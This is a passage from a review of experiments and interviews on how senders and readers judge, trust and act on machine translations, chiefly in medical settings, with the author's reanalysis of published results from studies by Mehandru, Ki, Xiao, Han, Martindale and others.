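| Epilepsy, with three drugs | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
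| Two antibiotics and their doses | high | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting from a vasovagal response | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | mild | 31% | 23% |

The wording of the labels may have caused part of the QE group's trouble. The only two high-risk sentences, about the antibiotics and the knee, both had the middle label, "retains most of the meaning", which could be read as permission to send the translation. But bilingual physicians judged six of the ten sentences with this label inadequate. The epilepsy sentence had the lowest label, and 80% of the QE group withheld it. When asked afterwards, physicians most wanted a simple indicator of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the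 errors were, and medically relevant types of error.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

Backtranslation may have improved the physicians' judgement or only made them withhold translations more often. Their decisions on the good translations would show which. Mehandru and colleagues report that the quality estimation (QE) group had higher confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA) on adequate sentences, while the backtranslation group had higher CWA on inadequate ones. A difference in caution would produce this pattern. They don't report how often physicians shared or withheld translations, but these rates can be roughly reconstructed.

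If confidence averaged 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong decisions, a CWA of 0.086 means that the backtranslation group decided correctly on about 55% of sentences, or 15.5 of the 28. Assuming also that all seven sentences in the table were inadequate, and that the group withheld the 13 inadequate sentences at the average rate for those seven, 79%, it made 10.3 correct decisions on inadequate sentences and 5.2 on the 15 adequate ones. These physicians would therefore have handed over only about a third of the adequate translations. The same calculation gives a very different result for the QE group.

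| Feedback | Good translations shared | Bad translations shared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE label | 79% | 57% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Backtranslation | 35% | 21% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

By these estimates, the groups were about equally poor at telling good translations from bad, but they differed in how willing they were to share them. Changing the assumed confidence to 3 or 5 alters the numbers but not that conclusion. But the seven published sentences may not be typical of all 13, and if the authors picked them to show a contrast, the real difference in willingness to share was smaller.

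The comparison with the first round supports the same conclusion. The backtranslation group's overall score barely changed, so if they withheld more bad translations than before, they must also have withheld more good ones or become less sure of their right decisions. They also trusted the technology less, rating how confident they would be using their system in clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, while the QE group rated the QE system at 2.6.

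One example shows why a backtranslation would have this effect. A sentence telling a patient that they had lost consciousness after getting an IV placed came back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The QE model gave the translation its best label, but a careful physician might well refuse to send it after reading such odd English. As Somers pointed out, the oddness could come entirely from the translation back into English.

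Withholding more translations can still be the better policy. In the reconstruction, the backtranslation group shared 4.7 fewer bad translations than the QE group but withheld 6.6 more good ones. This is better overall if sharing a bad translation does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as withholding a good one, as it surely does when the translation gives an antibiotic dose.

But nearly half of these sentences were bad, compared with at most one in ten of the Chinese translations in Kong, Fernandez and colleagues' *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. If one sentence in ten were bad and the physicians kept the same habits, then for every 100 sentences the backtranslation group would share 3.6 fewer bad translations and withhold about 40 more good ones. To justify that, sharing a bad translation would have to do about 11 times as much harm as withholding a good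 one. That may be true for the sentence about antibiotics, but it seems unlikely for the one about a drained knee.

### Four kinds of feedback on planted errors

Ki and colleagues published enough detail for discrimination to be measured directly. Their participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanting to pass it on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They judged each of 20 sentences before and after seeing one kind of feedback. One of the 73 participants was excluded for failing both attention checks, which left 18 in each of four groups. Participants earned a bonus if more than 70% of their decisions were correct, and 25 did.

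The researchers used artificial errors, taken from a set of altered human translations of COVID-19 texts. Of the ten sentences that were safe to share, five had no error and five had harmless changes, such as a synonym or a spelling mistake. Nine of the ten unsafe sentences contained a critical change. Six of these changes altered the meaning, two left something out and one added something. The tenth had only a changed word of degree, which the researchers' scheme classed as minor, but bilingual annotators still thought the sentence needed review.

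The first group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish text, with different colours for minor, major and critical errors. The second read a short assessment by Llama 3 70B, a 2024 language model instructed to evaluate the translation without saying whether to share it. The third saw a backtranslation from Google Translate. The fourth saw a table of AskQE's questions with the answers from the original and the backtranslation, coloured orange if they matched and blue if they differed.

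| Feedback | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Language-model explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 | 0.86 | 1.53 |

In this experiment, the group that saw backtranslations became clearly better at distinguishing good translations from bad ones. They shared 81% of good translations, up from 69%, and 38% of bad ones, down from 49%. Greater caution alone would have lowered both percentages.

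The paper's main text can be confusing about the size of these gains. It reports improvements of 9.31% for explanations, 18.7% for backtranslation and 16.1% for the question tables, but an average of 8.32% over all four groups, which is lower than any of the three. The appendix shows that the three separate figures are relative (backtranslation's rise from 60.3% to 71.6% is 18.7% of the starting value), while the average is in percentage points. In relative terms, the average would be about 13%.

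Ki and colleagues name the question tables as the most effective feedback because the group that saw them had the highest final accuracy, but that group also had the highest accuracy before seeing any tables. Accuracy improved slightly more with backtranslation, so *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies between translations of farm machinery manuals, describes backtranslation as the feedback that raised accuracy most. The two groups' gains in d′ were practically the same, at 0.67 each, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either kind of feedback.

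The evidence for the other rankings is weaker than the reported p-values imply. Each group made 360 decisions, and the standard errors in the main text match those for 360 independent ones. But 18 people made these decisions, 20 each, and a person who is good at the task will get many of them right. The appendix prints wider intervals that appear to allow for this. With those, the question tables' lead over highlighted errors is about two standard errors, on the border of significance, instead of the reported p-value below 0.001. Their lead over explanations is about one and a half, which could well be chance. (The interval printed for backtranslation is a copy of the one for the question tables, so nobody can check it this way.)

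Ki and colleagues' study also had no group that judged each sentence twice without feedback, and neither did the physicians' experiment. People may correct some mistakes simply by looking again. In Ki and colleagues' study, the group shown highlighted errors gives a rough estimate of this effect, because participants found the highlights hard to use and the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the highlights had no effect, a second look accounted for that group's 5.4-point gain and for about half of what backtranslation seemed to add. This is less of a concern for the physicians' experiment. The physicians shown backtranslations also judged everything twice and improved by only 0.7 points, so a second look alone probably didn't produce the QE group's 8.4-point gain, unless backtranslation hid the benefit of looking again by making judgments worse.

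### Why senders pass on bad translations

Ki and colleagues conclude that their participants are better at recognising good translations than at identifying problematic ones. But the participants were also inclined to share, which by itself would make them right more often about good translations than bad ones. If bad translations are hard to spot, senders need more informative feedback, but if senders are too willing to share, telling them how many translations in the set are bad might help just as much and would be easy to try.

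The language model's explanations seem to have worked partly by making senders less willing to share. Participants rated them 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslation and the question tables. One participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Ki and colleagues didn't score the explanations for correctness, so when a participant followed one and made a wrong decision, we can't tell whether Llama had misjudged the translation or the participant had misread the explanation. A current language model would probably misjudge fewer translations, so this part of the study is the most likely to be out of date.

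Participants rated highlighted errors lowest for helpfulness and highest for mental effort. The highlights marked Spanish words, and one participant called them useless because they did not explain what those words meant. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, highlights on the senders' own English words did not help either, but the underlying QE model was weak. None of the three experiments combined a good error detector with highlights on the sender's own text.

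Ki and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing explicit feedback, which assesses the translation for the user, from implicit feedback, which lets users compare and decide for themselves. They count highlights and explanations as explicit, and backtranslations and question tables as implicit. The question tables don't fit this well, since a blue answer is a fairly direct warning. "If the statement is blue, I double check the phrase again," one participant wrote. A simpler account is that backtranslations and question tables both put the content of the Spanish text into English, where a participant could see that "mild" had become "severe". Highlights show only where an error might be, and explanations give only a model's assessment of it. Separating the two accounts would require an experiment with explicit feedback that also shows the changed meaning, such as a backtranslation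 with the important differences marked.

### Why backtranslation helped in Spanish and not in Chinese

Seeing a backtranslation made the physicians more cautious, but it made Ki and colleagues' participants more discerning. The most likely reason is that the two experiments involved different kinds of errors. Ki and colleagues' participants saw human translations with a planted error in otherwise good Spanish, so Google Translate turned most of the text back into clean English and the changed fact stood out. Google Translate had not made that error itself, whereas in the physicians' experiment it translated in both directions. It added awkward phrasing on the way, so a strange English sentence was a much poorer sign of a bad Chinese one. A system that translates in both directions can also undo its own mistake on the return trip, as Babelfish did with "tit for tat".

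Planted errors are easier to study because researchers know where they are and can balance their number. But an omission planted in a human translation may not resemble one made by a language model. If a model omits a line about rescue medication because the line's wording is unusual, the surrounding text may be unusual too, and the backtranslation will contain other differences that distract the sender.

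The languages also matter. Spanish shares many words with English, and Ki and colleagues' participants rated their Spanish at 1.83 on a five-point scale, so many could read some words and very simple sentences. They could distinguish good translations from bad to some extent before they had any help. The physicians could not read any Chinese characters. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, senders who knew Polish or Russian, which are related to Czech, were more confident than other senders and produced better translations. A little knowledge of the language may help a sender decide whether a difference in the backtranslation comes from the original translation or from translating it back.

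The consequences of withholding a translation also differed. The physicians' imagined patient could rely on an interpreter's explanation instead and so lost little if they withheld a sentence, which made caution a sensible response to a strange backtranslation. Ki and colleagues' participants chose between sharing a translation and sending it for bilingual review, and their bonus treated sharing a bad translation and sending a good one for review as equal mistakes. It therefore made sense for them to share a translation that was more likely good than bad, and for the physicians to require a higher probability that it was good.

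These differences occur together, so comparing the published results cannot show how much each contributed. The QE results have the same problem. A label on the whole sentence helped the physicians, while highlighted words did little for the other senders, but the three studies used different QE models, and only the physicians saw the score explained in words they could act on.

### Newer tests, and the price of refusing

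No exact replication of any of the three experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. One of the newer designs replaces the QE model with a person who receives the translation. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded short requests, for example to a pharmacist or a hotel. Software translated each recording into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about the translated message, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation. The senders rated the translation twice, first from the Portuguese text alone and then after learning how well the exchange had gone.

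On a five-point scale, the ratings fell once senders knew the outcome, from 4.06 to 3.87 among white American speakers, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black American speakers and from 3.76 to 3.35 among Hindi speakers. The ratings also became more spread out, which suggests that senders began to separate the translations that had worked from those that hadn't. The Hindi speakers had reason to lower their ratings the most, because the checkers scored translations of their speech about 14 points out of 100 below those of white Americans' speech. The same message is more likely to be mistranslated when the sender has an accent that the software handles badly.

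The senders' final ratings correlated more strongly with the share of correctly answered questions (0.63) than with the checker's overall score (0.56) or the best automatic metric (0.49). Attanasio and colleagues recommend question answering as a measure of whether a translation is usable. The senders had seen the answers before rating, so the correlation partly reflects what information they found persuasive. But they had also seen the checker's score and gave it less weight. This is consistent with the result for question tables in Ki and colleagues' study, which provide the same feedback with software in place of the reader.

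Attanasio and colleagues measured senders' opinions by asking how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the translation and whether they would use it in real life. A single underlying factor accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the three answers, so asking about intended reliance added almost nothing to asking about trust. Whether people would actually send the message is a separate question, as Lee and See's distinction implies, and the study had no right answer to compare that decision with.

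Another design from 2026 deducts points for caution. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who receive translations, but their scoring would suit senders equally well. Forty-five participants with varying knowledge of French heard French sentences and read machine translations of them. They could replace the machine translation of any sentence with a professional one before a language model used the passage to answer a question. A right answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each replacement, and a wrong answer lost 6.

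In a passage of four sentences, replacing one sentence took 3 points off the score. Leaving in an error that spoiled the answer lowered the score by 18 points, from a gain of 12 to a loss of 6. Replacing a sentence was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such an error was above 3/18, or one in six. This is the threshold rule for the doctor's sheet, with c = 3, L = 18 and a professional translation that is never wrong.

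Highlighting errors raised the share of right answers from 64.6% to 70.0% but lowered the average total score from 46.9 to 38.5, because participants spent points to replace almost anything that was highlighted. Participants given written transcripts of the French got 68.0% of answers right and had a higher average score, 49.8. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 15 people. The highlights were also better than a real tool could provide, since the software that made them had access to a correct English version of the speech.

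The highlights ranked first of the three conditions by right answers but last by points. If Mehandru and colleagues had penalized their physicians for every good translation they withheld, the gap between the QE label and backtranslation would likewise have depended on the size of the penalty. Physicians who withheld most of the sentences would have scored higher than those who sent everything if the penalty was small, and lower if it was large.

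## Experiments in which readers act on a translation

A patient who receives the doctor's Chinese sheet has to decide what to do with it and may have no other source to consult.

### Trust after a clumsy translation and a misleading one

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, cite the arrest as an example of what can happen when people trust a wrong translation. They showed 89 American adults five news passages in English, all produced by MT systems from a 2016 contest. The fourth passage was a good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32, and a misleading one for 28, which read well but had a different meaning from the original. The other four were good translations that everyone saw. After reading a passage, participants rated their trust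 in the system, read a human translation of the same passage, and rated their trust again.

The clumsy translation lowered average trust from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21 points, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to lower trust more. In an earlier experiment on face recognition, people had lost the most trust after accepting a wrong suggestion and then learning of the mistake. Here, average trust in the misleading passage itself barely changed after people read the human translation, going from 3.00 to 3.11.

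Some of these readers may never have noticed the contradiction. Martindale and Carpuat checked readers' understanding of the misleading passage but not of the human version, and nobody lost anything by being misled. The study also used only one passage of each kind. Readers had good reason to distrust the clumsy one, which was fairly inaccurate as well, and so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers got a simple question about it wrong. Readers' trust recovered as soon as they saw another good translation.

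In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) asked 63 professional translators to judge machine translations of TED talks into English, at first without seeing the originals. They counted a translation as believable if its meaning seemed likely to match the original's. Believability correlated very strongly with fluency (0.94) and less strongly with adequacy (0.73). Some fluent sentences were too strange to believe, such as "we need a human body. we should eat it". But about 22% of the translations that scored below average for adequacy were believable.

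These systems are now old, and clumsy wording is a less useful warning of errors than it was. According to *When Good MT Goes Bad* (2024), a dissertation on misleading translations, early neural systems already produced fluent but inadequate text more often than the statistical systems they replaced. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers could tell whether a person or a machine had translated a literary excerpt in only 34 of 60 cases, not significantly better than guessing. They did tend to rate the human translations as more acceptable, so they noticed some difference in quality, but that kind of quality doesn't show whether a translation gives the right dose of a medicine.

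### Choosing a picture in the museum

A loss of trust matters only when it changes what a reader does. Xiao and colleagues asked visitors to the language museum in Washington to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker, who had lost something there, from four short messages. For each message, visitors saw the Spanish and an English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures showed the place described, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and learned whether they had chosen correctly. The results cover 452 people who finished the task on their own.

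The first and last translations were correct for every visitor, and the middle two contained errors. One group saw fluency errors, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol". Another saw errors of meaning that did not affect the choice of picture. A third saw errors of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

Some of the harmless and harmful errors were the same mistranslation shown with different pictures, so an audit of the text alone would have scored them identically. In one case, a Spanish message about several small screens became "There were several girls in glasses". In the harmful version, the right picture showed a set of framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses on a large screen. In the harmless version, the right picture was a globe of screens showing women in glasses, so a reader who believed the mistranslation would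 still choose correctly.

The next table summarises the results by visitors' self-reported knowledge of Spanish. "Noticed" means visitors rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed errors of meaning | Chose worse when the error pointed to the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | no | no | yes |
| Some | 353 | yes | no | yes |
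| High | 36 | yes | yes | no |

In the statistical model, the harmful errors cut visitors' odds of choosing correctly to about a ninth of what they were with a good translation. For example, if 90% chose correctly with a good translation, only about 50% would do so with a harmful error. The size of the effect varied with how much Spanish the visitors knew.

The results for the smallest groups are less certain. Xiao and colleagues were surprised that visitors with no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, which English speakers had noticed in a pretest. But only about 21 of these visitors saw fluency errors, two each, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real effect. Only about 12 fluent Spanish speakers saw the harmful errors, so the study may also have failed to detect slightly worse choices among them.

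### Belief, or nothing better to do?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors with little Spanish followed wrong translations because they could not assess them, not because they were confident in them. Readers who already have doubts need a way to check a translation or someone to ask, rather than the warning that would help a reader who believes too readily.

Their main evidence is that confidence ratings did not vary with the type of error. This fits either explanation, because a visitor who believes every translation and one who doubts every translation equally would both be as confident about the girls in glasses as about a correct sentence. People with less Spanish were less confident overall, which is more informative because it suggests a general doubt. However, the effect was small, with each step up in Spanish raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by about a quarter.

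Other results suggest that visitors believed the translations. Visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish rated translations with errors of meaning about as favourably as correct ones. At the end, visitors also chose which of three strategies they had used: intuition or no strategy, comparing the two texts, or relying on their own Spanish. "No strategy" could mean that a visitor saw no need to check or did not know how.

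A more direct test would be to check how the visitors who chose the wrong picture had rated the translation a moment earlier. Those who rated it correct probably believed it, and those who rated it unclear or problematic followed it despite their doubts. Xiao and colleagues collected both answers for every message but did not report them together.

The task also limits what the experiment can show about reliance, because visitors had to choose one of two pictures and could not reject the translation or ask a Spanish speaker. Those who knew no Spanish could otherwise only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, so following the translation was the better choice for anyone who thought it even slightly more likely to help than to mislead. Visitors who followed bad translations over-relied on them if judged by the outcome, but most made a sensible choice given what they knew at the time. The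 experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong translations mislead people, but weaker evidence that people rely on them inappropriately.

Visitors who saw harmful errors were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish. Xiao and colleagues think that losing points prompted them to do this, but comparing the two did not help those with little Spanish. The choice of sentences may partly explain this. The Spanish for "small screens" was *pantallas chicas*, and a beginner who knows *chicas* as "girls" would take it as confirmation of the mistranslation. In another message, the writer said they had seen a story come to life, and the software translated *historia* as "history", which the word can also mean. Two of the four harmful sentences contained a Spanish word that would reassure a beginner, so a little Spanish might have been more useful with other sentences.

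After the task, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 out of 5 for those who had seen harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 for harmful ones and 2.81 for fluency errors. Xiao and colleagues report that both of the other groups differed significantly from the harmless group, and conclude that experiencing errors can lead people to reconsider relying on MT. The differences are small, though, and fluency errors that did visitors no harm lowered willingness at least as much as errors that led them to the wrong picture. This is consistent with the 2018 result, in which clumsy text reduced trust the most. No group saw only correct translations, so the study can't show how much willingness fell overall.

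### Paying for a better translation

Participants in Han and colleagues' experiment could reject a translated sentence by giving up points for a professional translation. They worked through 16 short passages of French speech, translated by Whisper, a speech translation system from 2022. A language model answered the question about each passage, so participants could not use their own general knowledge to make up for a bad translation. In a passage of four sentences, a right answer earned 12 points, minus 3 for each sentence replaced, and a wrong answer lost 6.

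The threshold of one in six for replacing a sentence holds only when no other sentence could spoil the answer. For the general case, let P be the chance of a right answer if the participant keeps every sentence, and g the chance that replacing one particular sentence turns a wrong answer into a right one. The expected scores are:

Keep every sentence: 12P − 6(1 − P) = 18P − 6

Replace one sentence: 9(P + g) − 6(1 − P − g) = 15(P + g) − 6

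Replacing the sentence is worthwhile if g is greater than P/5. When other sentences are also doubtful, this threshold falls below one in six, because participants paid for replacements only if the answer was right. If P is one half, for example, g needs only to exceed one in ten.

Han and colleagues chose passages with many errors. In 11 of the 16 passages, the machine translation caused the model to answer wrongly. The next table gives the expected results of some simple strategies, assuming that every passage had four sentences and that a single sentence caused each wrong answer.

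| Strategy | Right answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace nothing | 31% | −6 |
| Replace one sentence at random | 48% | 20 |
| Replace two at random | 66% | 30 |
| Replace three at random | 83% | 23 |
| Replace everything | 100% | 0 |
| Replace only the sentences that matter | 100% | 159 |

The 45 participants averaged 67.5% correct answers and 45 points. Replacing two sentences at random in every passage would have been almost as accurate but scored about 15 points lower, so the participants had some ability to pick out the damaging sentences. Their average score was still 114 points short of perfect.

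The published accuracies and scores are enough to calculate how much participants paid for replacements when they had no help, when they had a transcript of the French, and when they had highlighted errors.

| Help | Right answers out of 16 | Points before charges | Charges | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 90 | 43 | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 10.9 | 100 | 50 | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 11.2 | 106 | 67 | 38.5 |

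Participants who saw highlights earned about 16 more points than those who had no help, but were charged 24 more. Highlighted words had helped the senders in Ki and colleagues' experiment very little, but here they led readers to pay for many more replacements. Whether buying these was a mistake depends on the price. If replacements had cost a third as much and participants had behaved the same way, the highlights group would have matched the transcript group's score.

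The averages also obscure a large difference between participants who knew more French and those who knew less. The next table gives average scores, with the number of people in brackets.

| Help | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 (5) | 30.0 (5) | 71.0 (5) |
| Transcript | 34.0 (4) | 56.7 (6) | 54.2 (5) |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 (4) | 34.1 (7) | 43.0 (4) |

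Highlights slightly raised the scores of people with basic or intermediate French but lowered those of fluent speakers by 28 points. Fluent speakers answered about 70% of questions correctly with or without highlights, but lost about 59 points in charges with them and 35 without. They may have replaced sentences they would otherwise have judged fine.

Han and colleagues recommend transcripts, especially for people with intermediate French, whose scores rose from 30.0 to 56.7. They report this gain as statistically significant, but it comes from comparing six people with five. In a group of five, one person scoring 50 points lower than expected lowers the average by 10 points. The drop for fluent speakers is equally uncertain. Han and colleagues suggest that transcripts may have led these speakers to listen less carefully, which is plausible but untested.

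### Who learned, and from which errors

Han and colleagues were mainly interested in users' mental models of MT, their understanding of when a system works and when it fails. A reader with a good mental model would know which sentences to doubt before seeing any feedback. To see whether participants developed one, the researchers tracked their scores across the 16 passages and their regret, which is the gap between a participant's score on a passage and the highest possible score.

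Scores rose and regret fell for fluent and intermediate French speakers. Intermediate speakers improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. Among people with basic French, accuracy stayed about level but scores fell, because they replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

Participants learned fastest from translations that were incomplete or unnatural, and from errors caused by noisy audio or similar-sounding words. They were already fairly good at spotting errors in rare words and names, so they had less to learn about those. They had the most trouble learning from the subject matter, and few seem to have used the fact that the system did worse on sport than on science. When asked what they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal translation. Like the readers in 2018, they were judging mainly by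 how the English sounded.

The rising scores are not conclusive evidence of a better mental model, because most of the passages contained a damaging error and a participant could do better just by learning to replace more sentences. Replacing two random sentences per passage instead of none raises the expected total from −6 to 30. Han and colleagues could separate the two effects by tracking how often participants replaced damaging sentences and how often they replaced harmless ones. They also don't report varying the order of the passages. If everyone saw the same order, some of the improvement could come from easier passages later on. With only 11 faulty passages, the results for each kind of error depend on a few texts.

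The finding that fluent French speakers were better at judging translations is partly a result of how Han and colleagues formed the groups. They started with participants' ratings of their own French, which are often unreliable, and then adjusted the groups using four extra tasks in which participants rated translations. People whose ratings were close to those of an automatic metric could move up a group, and people whose ratings were far from it could move down. Participants who were good at judging translations were therefore more likely to count as fluent. Some of the advantage is surely real, since fluent speakers can understand the French, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

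The museum visitors with some Spanish gained less from their knowledge, since they could not detect errors of meaning. Each visitor saw only two errors, and two of the four harmful sentences contained a misleading word. Han and colleagues' intermediate group had 16 passages to practise on and probably knew the language better. Its members had rated their French at four on a five-point scale or qualified by judging translations well. The "some Spanish" group made up 78% of visitors and must have included many beginners.

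### Showing readers a second translation

Another way to help readers is to show them two translations so they can look for disagreements. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested this with 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency who knew little or no Persian. The analysts read machine-translated comments from Persian news sites about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS, and marked each one as relevant or nothing to report. In their usual work, a human translator checks a relevant text before anyone reports on it, so a wrong choice wastes the translator's time or misses something important, but a mistranslation should not go straight into a report.

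Twelve analysts saw output from one neural system and 14 saw output from two. For half the tasks, both groups also saw a word-for-word translation from an older system built on dictionaries and rules. According to the statistical model, an analyst who judged relevance correctly 75% of the time with one neural translation would reach about 87% with two, 82% with one plus the word-for-word version, and 84% with all three. Neither addition reliably helped analysts judge whether a comment was positive or negative about its subject, so Martindale and Carpuat advise against using the method for tasks that require closer understanding.

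The word-for-word output was as clumsy as any in the 2018 experiment, with fragments such as "long live+Hizbollah". Only 35% of the analysts liked using it, but 85% liked having it alongside a neural translation. Several used it to look for keywords, and it helped them identify whom a comment was about. Readers can evidently use a clumsy translation when they know what it is good for and also have a smoother one.

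The gain from a second neural translation may be smaller in ordinary work, because Martindale and Carpuat chose comments so that each set of about 15 included at least two where the first system's output was potentially misleading and the second system's was good enough to convey the main point. All three systems also predate current language models. They suggest asking one language model for several translations, but these might share the same mistake, whereas the study deliberately used two neural systems trained on different data.

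The analysts were also more likely to be right when they were confident. This result is not directly comparable with the museum study, where Xiao and colleagues found that confidence did not vary with the type of error but did not report whether confident visitors chose correctly more often. Confident visitors may have done so, since people with more Spanish were both more confident and harder to mislead. The analysts had some advantages, including at least three months' experience of this kind of work and the rest of the conversation as context.

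### When a better translation makes no difference

Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, tested what readers learn from a whole medical booklet. They recruited Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London who preferred medical information in those languages. The healthy volunteers imagined they were helping a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers randomly gave each of them a Google Translate version or a professional translation of a booklet about the treatment, then tested whether the volunteers understood that the treatment prolongs life but does not cure the disease.

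An independent assessor found 11 critical errors in the machine translation and one in the professional version. One error turned a statement about what the medicine does into an instruction for the patient to kill as many myeloma cells as possible. Yet 10 of the 61 people who read the machine translation understood the purpose of the treatment, as did 9 of the 60 who read the professional one. The two groups also gave the language similar ratings for clarity.

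The two translations may still have differed in quality, because so few people understood either version that the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The statistical interval for the odds of understanding one version relative to the other runs from less than half to about three times. On a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure myeloma, only 44% of all readers answered correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Many probably expected cancer treatment to aim at a cure, and neither version of the booklet changed their minds.

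One to two weeks later, 91 of the volunteers took part in a simulated consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Of those who received a consent form in English only, 35% understood the purpose of the treatment, compared with 60% of those whose form also included a professional Bengali translation. Hibbs and colleagues did not test whether a machine-translated form would have helped as much.

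## How people use machine translation at work and in daily life

The volunteers in the London consultation spoke to the doctor through a professional interpreter, but many people use machine translation because they don't have one. They have to decide whether to rely on the translation during a ward round or with a sick child beside them. Interviews and court cases describe these decisions less exactly than experiments do, but they include the hurry, the follow-up questions and the other person's reactions.

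### No interpreter at six in the morning

For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (2022), Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi interviewed 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives across the United States by video, for 20 to 45 minutes each. They recruited through participants' contacts, and 15 of the 20 worked in family medicine or in obstetrics and gynaecology. A sample recruited this way can show how clinicians come to use MT but not how many do.

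The clinicians preferred a certified interpreter and mostly used software when getting one took too long or was impossible. One family doctor described waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning, in the middle of a ward round, before giving up and using Google Translate. Another typed messages back and forth with a Russian-speaking patient on a Sunday, when the hospital had no interpreter. A nephrologist thought that one or two short questions did not justify calling an interpreter.

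In the threshold rule, c was high that morning and that Sunday because waiting might not have brought anyone. For the nephrologist, c was only the time a call takes, but two questions didn't seem to justify even that. In the 2023 experiment with physicians, by contrast, withholding a sentence took no more effort than sharing it.

The clinicians also considered the stakes, but they often judged them by legal risk. They treated an interpreter as mandatory when a patient had to consent to treatment. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate," the nephrologist said. For simple questions about pain or nausea, and for taking a medical history, they made do with the software or the few words they shared with the patient. This protects clinicians, but legal risk is a poor guide to harm. A patient may still get the right operation after only half understanding the consent form, but may get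 the wrong drug if the history omits a penicillin allergy.

Taking a history is also harder for the software than asking whether something hurts, because it has to translate the patient's answers into English. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review by Genovese and colleagues, which found that MT was often accurate enough for brief, simple messages translated from English. Errors were more common in longer discussions, in non-European languages and in translation into English. Some clinicians may therefore use MT most freely for a task it does relatively badly.

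The most common use was safer, with 19 of the 20 clinicians using Google Translate to check particular words when they already knew some of the patient's language. A Spanish-speaking obstetrician looked up vocabulary this way but had never used the software for long passages in an unfamiliar language. Mehandru and colleagues also write that only "a handful" had used translation systems before, presumably meaning for whole conversations. A survey that asked clinicians only whether they use Google Translate would not separate those who know some of the language, and can catch many errors, from those who don't and can catch almost none.

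In a 2013 survey by Turner and colleagues, almost a third of local health departments in the United States had used machine translation for written materials because they had no budget for professional translators.

### Parents who translate the sheet themselves

Patients and their families also use machine translation, and the hospital may not know. Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, interviewed 22 pediatric clinicians and 20 caregivers who between them spoke 11 languages other than English. One Spanish-speaking caregiver photographed the instructions on a medicine and used Google Translate to learn how to give it and how many times a day. A Kinyarwanda speaker used the software for forms at the front desk. A Pashto speaker whose daughter had severe tooth pain could not get an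 interpreter and put everything into Google Translate.

This affects the doctor's decision about the Chinese sheet. If the doctor withholds a doubtful translation, the family may photograph the English sheet at home and get another machine translation, which nobody at the hospital has seen. In that case q is roughly equal to p, and withholding the sheet achieves very little. The doctor may wrongly assume that q is zero because the family will go without a translation.

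Some of these caregivers relied on translations without trusting them much. An Uzbek speaker said they had to "double-check it, triple-check it". A Mandarin speaker wanted someone to test Google Translate because "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not". The museum visitors may also have followed a translation for lack of anything better, but a parent giving medicine can't simply guess, as the visitors could when choosing between two pictures.

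Human interpreters were not always a safe alternative either. An intensive care paediatrician had switched to Google Translate several times because interpreters were hard to hear or the answers made no sense, and once a family asked to turn the interpreter off. In the 2022 interviews, an obstetrician who understood Spanish sometimes had to correct interpreters, and so worried about what they were telling patients in other languages. Most experiments treat the professional translation as correct, but a clinician has to compare the software with whichever phone interpreter is available that day.

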